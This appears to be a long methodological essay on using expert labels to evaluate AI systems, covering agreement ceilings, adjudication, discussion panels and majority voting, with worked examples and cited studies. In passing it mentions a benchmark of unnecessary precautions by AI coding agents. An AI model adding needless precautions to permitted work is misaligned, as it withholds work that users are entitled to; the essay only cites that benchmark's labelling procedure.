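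*Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) compares a model's estimates of how safe street images look with people's ratings. People disagreed so much about the same image that a single rating had a reliability of only .138. With 7.4 ratings per image, the average rating had a reliability of about .54. The square root of that reliability, .737, is the ceiling on the model's correlation with the average ratings. The model's correlation was .262, just over a third of the ceiling, so noisy ratings account for only part of its poor result. The ceiling would have been .37 with one rating per image and about .91 with 30.

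The formula corrects only for random error. Its "true" correlation is with the average rating that a very large number of similar raters would give, even if they all underestimate the danger of a well-lit street with fast traffic.

### Agreement between experts as a ceiling

Many researchers use the simpler rule that a machine cannot match an expert more often than experts match each other. In the running example, this rule would set the ceiling at 80%, the rate at which pairs of experts agree. In *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance*, Boguslav and Cohen (2017) looked for the rule's origin in research on language processing. They found six papers that state it explicitly, some by prominent researchers, but none that cites a source. A professional literature search service found no source either.

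Boguslav and Cohen also collected 20 systems from six papers as counterexamples. The median agreement between the human annotators was .75, while the systems' median score was .836. One system judged whether people in real trials were lying, which the human annotators could do only slightly better than chance.

These counterexamples are weaker than they look because most of the papers measured agreement with kappa but performance with F1. F1 combines precision, the share of a system's positive answers that are right, with recall, the share of positive items it finds. Kappa and F1 are equivalent when chance agreement is close to zero, as when annotators mark phrases in a long text. On a yes-or-no task such as lie detection, kappa subtracts chance agreement and F1 does not, so a system can appear to beat the annotators for that reason alone.

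Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, avoided the mismatch by using the same measure for both comparisons. In their simulations, each item is a number, and annotators are more likely to answer "yes" to higher numbers. Two annotators split 1,000 training items evenly, and both label the same 100 test items. A simple statistical model learns from the training labels and then labels the test items. The average results over 100 repetitions were as follows.

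| | Model compared with each annotator | Annotators compared with each other |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | .67 | .58 |
| Cohen's kappa | about .35 | .16 |

A model can agree with annotators more often than they agree with each other. Suppose each annotator independently has a 70% chance of answering "yes" to an item. Any two annotators will then agree 58% of the time (.7² + .3²), while a model that always answers "yes" will agree with each of them 70% of the time.

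Richie and colleagues then varied the conditions to see when the result reversed. They gave the annotators different thresholds for "yes", made them more or less consistent, let the model answer partly at random, and let the annotators use a second piece of information that the model could not see. The model matched the annotators better than they matched each other in 46 of the 54 combinations. In all eight exceptions, the model lacked the second piece of information, and in seven it also answered partly at random. In the eighth, the annotators were at their most consistent, their thresholds were identical, and the hidden information mattered most.

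Different thresholds helped the model, because it learned a compromise between the two annotators and so agreed with each of them more than they agreed with each other. This was still true in the case that Richie and colleagues consider realistic, where the annotators had slightly different thresholds, a little information was missing, and the inter-annotator kappa was .61.

The reversals may explain why the rule seemed right for so long. Older systems missed much of what human readers use, so they usually scored below agreement. Mozetič, Grčar and Smailović (2016) defend the rule in *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification*, using more than 1.6 million tweets in 13 languages, which native speakers had labelled negative, neutral or positive. They trained their classifier on increasing amounts of data and compared its performance with the agreement between annotators, measuring both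 with Krippendorff's alpha. The classifier stopped improving at .536 for Polish, just below the annotators' .571, and peaked at .459 for Slovenian, just below their .485.

Other results in the same paper do not fit the rule. The Bulgarian classifier reached .378 although the annotators' agreement was .367, and the German one also exceeded its annotators' agreement of .344. On F1, even the Polish and Slovenian classifiers did better than the annotators. Mozetič and colleagues respond that agreement below .40 is too low to indicate how hard the task is. If they are right, the limit is a rule of thumb that applies only when agreement is high enough.

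For yes-or-no items with independent errors, the earlier arithmetic shows that a scheme can score above the rate at which experts agree. If one expert supplies the labels, then $r = q$ and a perfect scheme scores $q$. Agreement between two equally accurate experts, $q^2 + (1-q)^2$, is less than $q$ whenever they are fallible but better than chance. At 80% agreement, the cap is 88.7%, and a scheme should score above 80% once its true accuracy exceeds that of a single expert.

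The spam data support the same point without assuming that errors are independent. Each of the 80,476 messages had two volunteer labels, which agreed 89.9% of the time. If the careful labels are true, each set of volunteer labels was right on about 93% of messages. A perfect filter would therefore score about 93% against either set, three points above the agreement rate, which is the supposed ceiling. Both volunteer labels were wrong on 1,467 messages, about four times as many as independent errors would produce.

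Some recent work still treats agreement as an upper bound. In *TASTE* (2026), five designers compared pairs of AI-generated designs, and the majority vote became the label. The paper calls .741, the rate at which an average designer sides with the majority, the "natural upper bound" for a model. It also gives a second cap, .767, by assuming that a model is always right when the vote is 4–1 or 5–0 and guesses when it is 3–2. Neither figure is a hard limit, because a model that predicted 3–2 votes slightly better than chance and all the others perfectly would exceed both.

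Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, suggest that the advantage Richie and colleagues report could be due to chance. They calculate that when each answer has a 60% chance of matching the majority, scores on 100 items often fall anywhere between 50% and 70%. This is a good reason to distrust a single small test, but chance would almost never produce a difference as large as .67 against .58 in an average over 100 simulations. Their stronger point is that a model can match experts more often than the experts match each other and still be no better at finding the true answer.

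### How a scheme can score above expert agreement

A scheme can be more accurate than an individual expert by averaging out experts' random errors. One expert may be tired, careless or unsure, but a scheme that has learned from many answers can give the most common one. In *SciFigQual-Bench* (2026), an automated rater of scientific figures came within one point of the average human rating for 93.4% of figures, while pairs of human raters came within one point of each other for only 71.5%. The paper warns that the two percentages measure different things, since an average has less random error than one person's rating, and that they do not establish superhuman skill.

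A fairer comparison measures the individual expert against the same standard as the scheme. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) does this for ratings of how fluently people speak a second language. A single trained rater had a correlation of .62 with the consensus of 80 raters, and the automated scorer's correlation, corrected for reliability, was .83. The scorer therefore predicted the consensus better than one rater did, but it could still improve considerably, because the consensus was reliable enough to put the attenuation ceiling at .99.

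Averaging can raise a score above $A$ but not above $r$. A scheme can match at most a share $r$ of the labels by being right. Any further matches must come from items on which the label is wrong and the scheme gives the same wrong answer. This can happen unintentionally, and even without use of the labels, since a scheme's mistake and a panel's can come from the same textbook. A decomposition scheme could also acquire a panel's habits if its developers kept adjusting it until its answers matched the panel's.

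A well-known set of brain recordings from Temple University Hospital may be an example. Neurologists who classify electroencephalography (EEG) recordings, which show electrical activity in the brain, as normal or abnormal agree with each other on roughly 82% to 88% of them. Researchers had conjectured that no program would do much better than 90% on the Temple dataset, and for years none did. Zhu, Kandasamy and colleagues (2024) then reached 99.0% in *Window Stacking Meta-Models for Clinical EEG Classification*, with two or three errors on 276 test recordings in each run.

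Zhu and colleagues explain that a single team had labelled the whole dataset by consensus. A program trained on those labels can learn to reproduce the team's judgment, even if experts elsewhere might disagree with it. On a larger and more varied dataset, where software had extracted the labels from clinicians' written reports, a similar system reached only about 87% accuracy, close to the usual agreement between neurologists.

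There are possible explanations other than copying. The curators chose recordings relevant to distinguishing normal from abnormal, and their test labels agree completely with the clinicians' reports. The labels may be more accurate than a neurologist's routine reading, in which case $r$ is higher than we would infer from the agreement figures. The larger dataset may also have more labelling errors. We cannot distinguish between these explanations using the 99.0% score alone.

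It does, however, link the program's accuracy closely to that of the labels. The two sets of answers differ on only 1% of recordings, so their true accuracies can differ by at most one percentage point. In general,

$$|a-r| \le 1-m.$$

If the team was right on 98% of recordings, the program is right on 97% to 99%. If the team was right on only 90%, the program is right on 89% to 91%, and at least 9% of its answers repeat the team's mistakes. In that second case, a perfect program would have scored 90% against the team's labels, nine points lower than this one did.

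It is therefore reasonable to treat a score above the ceiling as a warning. Inoshita (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, makes this a fixed rule for programs that identify emotions in text. Inoshita attributes any such score to a ceiling estimate that was too low, a leak of test labels, or a mismatch in how the program and the ceiling were scored, and never counts it as evidence of superhuman performance.

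Inoshita also shows that the limit is hard to estimate from a few annotators. If the label comes from one annotator drawn at random, the best strategy is always to give the most popular answer, and the ceiling is the average share of annotators who would give it. The ceiling is different if the label is the majority vote. On GoEmotions, a dataset with about 3.4 annotators per text, different estimation methods implied that between 38% and 103% of one program's errors were unavoidable. A figure of 103% means that the program made fewer errors than the estimated minimum. The only claim that passed all of Inoshita's checks was that at least about a third of the errors were unavoidable.

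### Reporting results by level of agreement

A single value of $r$ does not show how much items differ. Labels are usually more trustworthy where the experts were unanimous than where they split three to two. Elangovan and colleagues examined how this affects comparisons between AI models and doctors, using 500 chest X-rays from Stanford. Five radiologists had independently marked each image for nine findings, such as fluid or an enlarged heart, and the majority vote on each finding became the label. Three other radiologists, whose answers were not used in the labels, served as the human benchmark.

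The paper models votes on the benchmark as flips of a biased coin. If a share $p$ of the panel voted for the majority answer, another radiologist from the same population should give that answer with probability $p$. This fits the data well. The three held-out radiologists averaged about .95 accuracy where the panel was close to unanimous. Where it split three to two, they averaged .63, compared with a predicted .60. The table compares these radiologists with Google's Gemini 3 on three findings.

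| Finding | Panel vote | Images | Held-out radiologists | Gemini 3 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support devices, such as tubes | 3–2 | 50 | .67 | .62 | .05 |
| | 4–1 | 105 | .90 | .77 | .13 |
| | 5–0 | 345 | .98 | .72 | .26 |
| Lung opacity | 3–2 | 106 | .62 | .59 | .03 |
| | 4–1 | 125 | .83 | .82 | .01 |
| | 5–0 | 269 | .96 | .89 | .07 |
| Enlarged heart | 3–2 | 142 | .66 | .63 | .03 |
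| | 4–1 | 196 | .79 | .72 | .07 |
| | 5–0 | 162 | .98 | .91 | .07 |

For support devices, the radiologists' lead falls from 26 points on unanimous images to five on split ones. On 50 images, Gemini 3's score alone has a standard error of about seven points, so that difference could easily be chance. The formula for compressed scores predicts a similar drop. If labels from a 3–2 vote are right 60% of the time, then $2r-1$ is .20, and a true gap of 26 points would appear as a gap of about five. Split images are probably also harder, so the true gap may differ between the two groups.

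Comparisons between AI models become unreliable for the same reason. The older Gemini 2.5 was clearly worse than Gemini 3 where the panel was unanimous, but appeared better where the panel split.

Some of the paper's more striking contrasts use F1 and are less reliable. For an enlarged heart, Gemini 3 nearly equalled the radiologists over all 500 images, with an F1 of .66 against .68, but fell far behind on the unanimous images, with .35 against .70. Only about six of those 162 unanimous images showed an enlarged heart, so the result there depends on a few images. For support devices, the models had a slightly higher F1 than the radiologists on split images, about .76 against .72, but a program that answered "yes" to every one of those images would have scored .73.

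Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for each level of agreement whenever even experts do not score highly. They also recommend reporting the number of items at each level, the share with positive labels and the number of experts who answered each item. For yes-or-no tasks, they advise against drawing conclusions from an overall score below 80%. Following this advice requires several answers per item and enough items at each level of agreement to support a comparison.

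The advice suits radiology better than decomposition experiments, because people want to decompose questions that are too hard to answer directly, and experts often disagree on those. A scheme might do well on unanimous questions because they are easy, and those results would not show whether decomposition helps with the questions on which experts disagree. Breaking results down by agreement is still better than reporting only an overall score, because it can show readers that the data don't settle this.

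The analysis also depends on the assumption that the majority label is correct. Elangovan and colleagues make this assumption openly, for tasks where they think no objective answer is available. If the majority is correct by definition, then $r$ is 100%, and a radiologist who sides with the minority has made a mistake. But whether a patient's heart is enlarged doesn't depend on how five radiologists vote, so the majority can be wrong.

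Scoring only the claims on which experts are unanimous does not remove this problem. In the running example, about 20 of the 140 unanimous claims have wrong labels. On those 140 claims, the perfect scheme would score about 85%, while the scheme built from the outdated textbook would score almost 100%.

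## Settling disagreements by adjudication

When experts disagree on an item, many researchers adjudicate, which means they add a step that turns the conflicting answers into one reference label. They usually don't review the items on which the experts agreed at the start, so any error the experts share on those items goes into the labels uncorrected.

### The main procedures

In the simplest procedure, a third expert decides the disputed items. In *Real-world validation of an AI-based non-mydriatic fundus camera*, a study of eye screening in Liberia, two optometrists graded retinal photographs for diabetic retinopathy, which damages blood vessels at the back of the eye. Neither saw the other's grades or the AI's. If they agreed, their grade became the label, and if they differed, a senior retina specialist decided. The specialist therefore could not correct cases where both optometrists gave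 the same wrong grade.

Studies differ in what they show the third expert. In *IdeaAMBIG* (2026), which tests whether descriptions of research ideas leave out details needed to carry them out, the senior adjudicator sees both annotators' answers as well as the source evidence, so the decision is not an independent third vote. In *Staging and Grading Advanced Periodontitis with Large Language Models*, a study of gum disease, the first two experts worked from full charts and X-rays. They disagreed on 12 of about 105 cases and settled five by discussion. A third specialist decided the other seven using only written summaries, because data-protection rules prevented access to the original records.

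Other researchers have the experts discuss their disagreements. For *ParanoiaEval* (2026), a benchmark about unnecessary precautions by AI coding agents, two experts review each record separately, then share their answers and reasons and discuss every disagreement until they agree on a label. Discussion can correct a slip by one expert, but it can also replace a right answer with a wrong one if the mistaken expert argues better.

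Some discussions never reach consensus, so researchers need a fallback. For *SafeTutors* (2026), a benchmark of AI tutors, a third reviewer decides. *Guidelines for the Annotation and Visualization of Legal Argumentation Structures* (2026) leaves routine disputes to the annotators and sends disputes about core concepts to the project lead or a domain expert. In *Eustachian tube dysfunction* (2018), Smith, Takwoingi and colleagues studied patients whose Eustachian tube, which links the middle ear to the throat, might not open or close properly. Three experts diagnosed each patient independently and discussed their disagreements by teleconference. If they still disagreed, a two-to-one vote settled the diagnosis.

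Unlike open discussion, the Delphi method hides who holds which view. Experts answer anonymously, read the group's answers and reasons, and revise their own over several rounds. Duggan, Reicher and colleagues (2021), in *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography*, used a similar procedure for chest X-rays. Three radiologists first judged each image alone. If they disagreed, they took turns labeling it again and leaving comments, without knowing one another's identities. Two rounds resolved 88% of disagreements, and a majority vote settled any that remained after the last round. Anonymity keeps experts from deferring to a well-known colleague, but a persuasive comment can still convince them of a wrong answer.

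Whatever the procedure, a panel that sees the answers of the method under test may be swayed by them, which makes the method look more accurate than it is. Medical researchers call this incorporation bias. Smith and colleagues withheld the results of every test they were evaluating except one that doctors already use routinely. Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues (2013) reviewed 81 studies in *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research*. Of the 53 that reported whether they withheld any results from the panel, only 23 withheld those of the test under study.

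### When a third expert does better than a third vote

Suppose only two experts answer the 200 claims in the running example, each is right on 88.7% of them, and their errors are independent. On average, they agree on 160 claims and are right on 157.5 of these and wrong on 2.5. A third expert of equal accuracy then decides the other 40 and gets 35.5 of them right. The final labels are right on 193 claims, or 96.5%.

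A majority vote among the same three experts would give exactly the same labels, provided that the third expert judges independently. Where the first two agree, the third vote cannot change the majority, and where they split, the third vote decides it. Calling the third expert an adjudicator saves 160 judgments but makes no label more accurate. (With more than two possible answers, the third expert may choose one that neither colleague gave. An adjudicator's answer then stands, whereas a vote produces no majority. This happened on 152 of 3,600 items in one stage of *SafeTutors*.)

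An adjudicator must be more accurate on the disputed claims than a third voter would have been to improve on the vote. That takes more time, better evidence or greater skill. The table shows how much a flawless adjudicator could raise accuracy when errors are independent and when the outdated textbook misleads everyone on 20 claims.

| Errors | Who decides the 40 split claims | Correct labels among the 160 agreed claims | Correct labels among the 40 split claims | Reference accuracy |
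|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | A third expert like the first two | 157.5 | 35.5 | 96.5% |
| Independent | Someone who is always right | 157.5 | 40 | 98.7% |
| 20 misleading claims | A third expert like the first two | 137.1 | 34.9 | 86.0% |
| 20 misleading claims | Someone who is always right | 137.1 | 40 | 88.5% |

With the misleading claims, a perfect adjudicator raises reference accuracy by only 2.5 points, because nearly 23 of the wrong labels are on claims that never reach adjudication.

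An ordinary third expert may also do worse on split claims than assumed in the table, since experts tend to split on hard ones. In Beigman Klebanov and Beigman's model, experts guess on hard items. An adjudicator who guessed would get 20 of the 40 split claims right, and the labels would be 80% accurate, no better than one expert's answers.

In practice, the number of errors missed depends on how items are chosen for adjudication. Cecil and Freedman (2026), in *Beyond Majority Vote*, had annotators look for factual errors in chatbots' answers to medical questions. They sent 834 sections to adjudicators, who found errors in most of them. The annotators had disagreed about only 402 of those sections. Another 389 were sent because a language model, GPT-5, had flagged an error that no annotator had marked. If the researchers had sent only the sections that annotators disagreed about, they would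 have labelled all 389 as correct.

Adjudication can also miss errors when a machine's answer counts as one of the first two opinions. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* compared an algorithm with the people who grade images for Thailand's screening programme. When the two agreed on an image that had not gone to adjudication, their shared grade became the reference label, so any mistake they shared counted as correct for both.

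### Adjudicated and majority labels on the same images

*Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) provides the clearest comparison of majority and adjudicated labels. Three retina specialists independently sorted 1,813 retinal photographs into five grades of diabetic retinopathy, then discussed every image on which they disagreed until they reached a consensus. The same three people therefore produced both sets of labels.

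The two labels matched on 1,700 images, or 93.8%. The adjudicated grade was more severe on 97 of the other 113 and less severe on 16. Most of the 113 were images that the majority had called free of disease.

These changes matter most when the question is whether a patient has moderate or worse disease. After discussion, the specialists put 210 images in that group. Their majority vote had identified 185 of them (88.1%), and each specialist alone had identified between 74% and 82%. The vote had therefore missed about one in eight of these cases, but this would barely lower an overall accuracy figure. Because most patients were healthy, the majority and adjudicated answers differ on only 35 of the 1,813 images (1.9%).

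The choice of labels also affected how much an algorithm seemed to improve. Krause and colleagues measured this by the area under the curve, which is the probability that the algorithm gives a randomly chosen diseased image a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. For moderate or worse disease, their new algorithm raised the area from .952 to .986 against the majority labels and from .942 to .986 against the adjudicated labels. For mild or worse disease, sharper images raised it by less than .01 against the majority labels, but from .952 to .984 against the adjudicated ones. If the adjudicated labels are more accurate, the smaller gains against the majority labels are what label errors should produce.

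Krause and colleagues treat the adjudicated labels as the truth, however, so the 88.1% strictly measures agreement between a panel's initial and adjudicated labels. The reasons for the changes are better evidence that the adjudicated labels were right. A retina specialist examined 193 images on which the specialists' consensus differed from the majority vote of three general ophthalmologists. The most common cause, in 36% of cases, was a missed microaneurysm, a tiny bulge in a blood vessel. Another 20% involved artefacts such as dust on the lens. Once somebody points out a bulge or a dust spot, the other graders can check the image themselves.

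The three specialists resolved some of their own disagreements by agreeing on more precise definitions, because the official ones were not always clear about where one grade stopped and the next began. This made their labels consistent, but another panel could have drawn the boundaries elsewhere.

Discussion changed much less in *Accuracy of the diagnosis of pneumonia in Canadian pediatric emergency departments*. Seven experts reviewed 247 children's cases, first with only the history and physical examination, then with blood counts and chest X-rays, and finally with follow-up information. The majority vote of their individual diagnoses agreed with the panel's eventual consensus at a kappa of .30 in the first stage, .76 in the second and .93 in the third. Once the experts had all the information, a simple vote would have produced nearly the same labels as the consensus, although all seven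 had independently agreed on only 30% of cases.

### Whether another panel would reach the same label

If discussion leads to the truth, separate panels should reach the same label. Duggan and colleagues tested this by dividing nine radiologists into two groups and having three from each group judge the same 1,100 chest X-rays. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha between individual radiologists and between the two panels, with each panel's answers combined in three ways.

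| Finding | Individuals | Majority vote | Positive if any reader says so | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airspace opacity (cloudy lung) | .44 | .62 | .43 | .61 |
| Enlarged heart | .51 | .66 | .63 | .68 |
| Oedema (fluid in the lungs) | .23 | .30 | .28 | .44 |
| Fracture | .51 | .64 | .75 | .74 |
| Nodule | .18 | .37 | .28 | .33 |
| Pneumothorax (air around the lung) | .37 | .51 | .55 | .51 |

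Discussion brought the panels closer together on fractures and oedema than voting did. It made little or no difference for opacity, enlarged hearts and pneumothorax, and agreement on nodules fell slightly. In one disputed case of pneumothorax, the panels reached opposite conclusions after discussing the same image.

Radiologists often overlook a subtle fracture but usually accept it once a colleague points it out, which explains the fracture result. Counting a fracture as present whenever any reader reported one worked as well as discussion (.75 against .74). Researchers who know that most errors on a task are oversights could therefore get much of the benefit of discussion without holding discussions.

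Smith and colleagues had two panels of three experts diagnose the same 20 patients. The panels gave the same diagnosis for 15, with a kappa of .55. The 95% interval runs from .21 to .89, so repeatability could be anywhere from poor to excellent. But if each patient has one correct diagnosis, the panels' average accuracy on these 20 cases was at most 87.5%, by the (1 + *A*)/2 limit. The researchers had decided beforehand that when the panels disagreed, they would prefer a diagnosis that all three members had reached independently over one that needed discussion, and a consensus over a two-to-one vote.

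Few researchers check repeatability. Of the 81 studies that Bertens and colleagues reviewed, 17 gave agreement figures, and only seven of those concerned the group's decision. Only 29 described how the panel handled disagreements. *Serum biomarkers for the early diagnosis of TIA*, the protocol for a study of minor strokes, did include a plan to test whether the panel's group decisions were reproducible.

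### Rank and persuasion

Some rules explicitly favour senior experts. In *Concordance in Basal Cell Carcinoma Diagnosis* (Silva-Clavería, Matas and colleagues, 2024), four dermatologists voted on which patterns were visible in skin lesions, and the most experienced one decided ties. A senior expert's influence can also build up over time. In *Intergrader Agreement on Qualitative and Quantitative Assessment of Diabetic Retinopathy Severity*, a senior specialist settled disagreements each week between doctors training in retinal medicine. After eight meetings, their agreement on severity reached a kappa of .91. They may have become better at recognising the disease or learned what the senior specialist would say. Agreement also rose after consensus meetings in *Diagnostic interobserver variability of atypia assessment in columnar cell lesions*, a study of expert breast pathologists, but this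 does not show that their diagnoses became more accurate.

None of these studies isolates the effect of rank. Researchers could test it by telling some panels but not others how senior each member was, then comparing how accurately the panels labeled items with known answers. Duggan and colleagues hid their readers' identities because of concerns about vocal leaders, but did not run a second version with names shown.

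Cecil and Freedman provide more direct evidence that arguments can change adjudicators' minds. Their medical experts first judged each section alone and then read comments from the annotators and GPT-5. Some who had initially seen no error changed their answer after reading the comments. The comments explained supposed errors, but nobody had written a defence of the sections they thought were correct, so the comments mostly persuaded experts towards finding errors. Cecil and Freedman warn that a compelling but incorrect comment could mislead an adjudicator.

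One comparison may show this happening. When medical experts adjudicated, 87% of the individual annotators' error marks counted as right, compared with 75% when the adjudicators were fact-checkers, who had to look for published evidence. Cecil and Freedman suggest that the comments may have swayed the medical experts more, or that the experts knew clinical details that the fact-checkers did not. For GPT-5's marks, the figure was 90% with both groups. This is some evidence against the first explanation, because GPT-5's comments should have swayed the medical experts too.

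Discussion can also make people more confident without changing many labels. In the Canadian pneumonia study, the experts' median certainty was 62 out of 100 when they judged the full information individually and 79 for the consensus diagnosis. Learning that six colleagues agree is a good reason to be more confident if they judged independently, but a weaker one if they all trained on the same textbook or deferred to the same speaker.

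### One more opinion or a better answer

Elangovan and colleagues argue that researchers should treat an adjudicator's label as one more expert's opinion, since a different adjudicator might have chosen differently. Cecil and Freedman, whose results support this, gave some sections to two adjudicators of the same kind. Pairs of medical experts agreed on 81% of these sections, and pairs of fact-checkers on 67%. By the same limit, their average accuracy was no higher than about 90% for the medical experts and 84% for the fact-checkers. These sections were contested, and adjudicators would probably agree more often on ordinary ones.

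The argument is weaker when adjudicators have evidence that the original experts lacked or overlooked. One of Duggan and colleagues' panels initially voted that a patient's heart was not enlarged. The dissenting radiologist then measured the width of the heart against that of the chest, which convinced the other two. Anyone could check that measurement, and a second panel that made it would probably have reached the same answer. Huang and colleagues' hidden claims are a similar case, since experts who had missed many of the errors accepted nearly all of them as errors when they saw how the researchers had made them.

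After discussion, Duggan and colleagues' two panels also agreed with each other more about fractures and oedema than their majority votes had, which suggests that discussion does more than produce another opinion. But this does not show that discussion made the panels more accurate. Most oedema disputes ended in "absent", so the panels could have converged only because both were reluctant to report faint signs. Testing that would require an independent record of which patients had fluid in their lungs.

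Adjudication is most convincing when an expert can point to evidence that settles the question. If a decomposition experiment asks whether a long report contains a particular admission, one expert can show the others the passage. When the question is how likely an event is in 2035, the experts can exchange reasons but cannot check the outcome, so persuasion may play a larger part in any consensus they reach.

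### Labelling first and reconciling afterwards

Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Thomson*, recommend the procedure they use to collect expert labels for testing AI models on legal, tax and other professional work. It is meant to keep the benefits of discussion while limiting social influence. The experts first independently label a small trial batch chosen to include varied and borderline cases, then discuss their disagreements and revise the instructions. Next, they label the full set independently. The researchers calculate agreement and send back only the disputed items for reconciliation. If two experts remain deadlocked, a neutral expert chosen in advance decides, so that the label doesn't go to whoever argues longer. The researchers use the reconciled answers as the reference labels, in preference to a majority vote.

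Chen and colleagues recommend this workflow from experience and do not report an experiment comparing it with others. Its order makes sense because once people have heard one another's views, nobody can recover what they would have said independently. Researchers who keep the original answers can still calculate agreement and compare the majority labels with the reconciled ones. A drawback of the trial batch is that experts who have just agreed on a rule will tend to apply it in the same way even where it is wrong, so their later agreement will overstate their accuracy.

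Reconciling only disputed items also leaves the experts' shared errors in place. Reviewing the items on which a scheme disagrees with the panel can expose some of these errors, but it favours the scheme if nobody reviews the items on which the two agree. A fairer check is to send the adjudicator a random sample of the items on which the experts agreed, mixed in with the disputed ones and without the experts' answers. In the running example, a sample of 40 from the 160 agreed claims would contain about six wrong labels if the textbook had misled both experts on 20 claims, and probably one or none if their errors were independent. The adjudicator can detect this difference, which agreement figures cannot show, but only by consulting a source other than that textbook.

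## Combining expert answers by majority and weighted vote

Researchers can get a single label from conflicting expert answers by collecting them independently and combining them by a fixed rule, usually a majority vote. Because the experts don't discuss their answers, a persuasive expert can't talk the others out of a correct one, but two experts who make the same mistake can still outvote a third who is right.

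### The accuracy of a majority

The standard result comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician who in 1785 calculated how often a majority is right. Suppose an odd number $K$ of experts answer a yes-or-no question, each has accuracy $q$, and their errors are independent. The majority is right when at least $(K+1)/2$ of the experts are right. Grofman, Owen and Feld (1983), in *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth*, give the formula, which in the notation used here is

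$$r = \sum_{j=(K+1)/2}^{K}\binom{K}{j}\,q^{j}(1-q)^{K-j}.$$

Each term is the probability that exactly $j$ experts are right. With three experts, all three are right with probability $q^3$, and exactly two are right with probability $3q^2(1-q)$, since any one of the three could be the one who is wrong. For the 88.7% experts in the running example, these probabilities are .699 and .266, so the majority is right on about 96.5% of claims. A perfect scheme would lose about 7 of 200 points against the majority's labels, compared with 22 or 23 against one expert's labels. With five experts, the majority is right on about 98.8% of claims, and the loss falls to two or three points.

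By Condorcet's theorem, the accuracy of a majority vote rises toward 100% as the panel grows if each expert does better than chance. To see why, suppose two more experts join. They can change the result only if the majority leads by one vote and both newcomers oppose it. A one-vote lead is right with probability $q$, the accuracy of a single expert. The newcomers therefore correct a wrong lead with probability $(1-q)q^2$ and overturn a right one with probability $q(1-q)^2$. The first probability is larger when $q$ is above one half. If $q$ is below one half, extra experts make the majority less accurate.

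Better labels also make schemes easier to tell apart. If the schemes' errors are independent of the panel's, a true accuracy gap of ten points between two schemes appears as 7.7 points when measured against one expert's labels and 9.3 points against the majority vote of three.

### Errors that more experts do not remove

The 96.5% figure depends on the experts' errors being independent. The next table compares independent errors with the two other explanations of the same 80% agreement: an outdated textbook that misleads every expert on 20 claims, and 80 hard claims on which every expert guesses.

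| Experts voting | All errors independent | 20 claims mislead everyone | Everyone guesses on 80 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.7% | 78.5% | 80% |
| 3 | 96.5% | 86.0% | 80% |
| 5 | 98.8% | 88.5% | 80% |
| 7 | 99.6% | 89.4% | 80% |
| Very many | 100% | 90% | 80% |

In the outdated textbook case, adding experts lets the majority outvote individual errors on the 180 ordinary claims, but every expert repeats the textbook's mistake on the other 20. A perfect scheme scored against a three-person majority would lose about 28 points instead of 7. When experts guess, a majority vote is no more accurate than a single guess, however large the panel.

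Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, prove a general version of this limit. Condorcet's model in effect gives each juror separate evidence of the defendant's guilt or innocence, but jurors in a real trial all see the same evidence. That evidence may point the wrong way, as when the wind blows an innocent person's hair to the crime scene. Dietrich and List assume that each juror is more likely than not to read the evidence as an ideal observer would. As the jury grows, the probability that the majority agrees with the ideal observer approaches 1, so the majority's accuracy approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading.

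The limit applies even to unanimous verdicts. Suppose guilt and innocence are equally likely beforehand, and the evidence misleads in one case in ten whether the defendant is guilty or innocent. By Dietrich and List's formula, a unanimous verdict from ten million jurors is then only 90% likely to be right.

Having experts label separately stops them from influencing each other, but it does not guarantee independence, as experimenters sometimes assume it does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* lists several common causes that remain: shared evidence, a shared method or set of concepts, and shared conditions such as heat or noise. It also gives a limit that applies to both problem columns of the table. As the number of experts grows, the accuracy of their majority vote approaches the share of cases in which the circumstances favour the truth, plus half the share in which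 they favour neither answer. The limit is 90% for the misleading textbook and 80% (60% plus half of 40%) for the hard claims.

A similar limit applies when experts give numbers and researchers average them. According to a formula in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, $J$ experts whose errors have correlation $\rho$ are worth only

$$\frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. At a correlation of .3, ten experts are worth 2.7 independent experts, and no panel of any size is worth more than 3.3. Recruiting a few people with different training may therefore help more than recruiting many with the same training.

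### Keeping only unanimous answers

How much researchers gain by dropping disputed items also depends on why the experts disagree.

| Explanation of the 80% agreement | Label accuracy, majority of three on all 200 claims | Label accuracy, three experts unanimous (claims kept) | Label accuracy, five experts unanimous (claims kept) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 96.5% | 99.8% (140) | almost 100% (110) |
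| Guessing on 80 claims | 80% | 92.9% (140) | 98% (125) |
| 20 claims mislead everyone | 86.0% | 85.4% (140) | 82.0% (111) |

The unanimity filter works well against independent errors and against guessing, which a majority vote can't fix. It slightly lowers accuracy when some claims mislead every expert. All 20 misleading claims pass the filter, while an ordinary claim is dropped whenever one expert makes a mistake, so misleading claims make up a larger share of those that remain. Enlarging the panel from three to five then makes the labels less accurate, even though unanimity among five experts seems more convincing.

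The filter also changes the mix of cases the experiment tests. In the chest X-rays that Elangovan and colleagues analysed, the majority found an enlarged heart in 30% of the 500 images, but in only 4% of the 162 unanimous ones. A unanimity filter would thus discard two thirds of the images and about 145 of the 151 enlarged hearts. For support devices such as tubes, which are easier to see, it would keep 345 images and change the share of positives only slightly, from 52% to 46%.

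Dropping hard items can hide the whole benefit of decomposition. Suppose a scheme raises accuracy on the 80 hard claims from 50% to 90% and changes nothing on the easy ones. Over all 200 claims, this is a gain of 16 points. If only the 140 unanimous claims are kept, the true gain is less than six points, because only 20 of them are hard. Half of those 20 also have wrong labels, so measured accuracy would not rise at all on average.

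### Scoring against the full spread of votes

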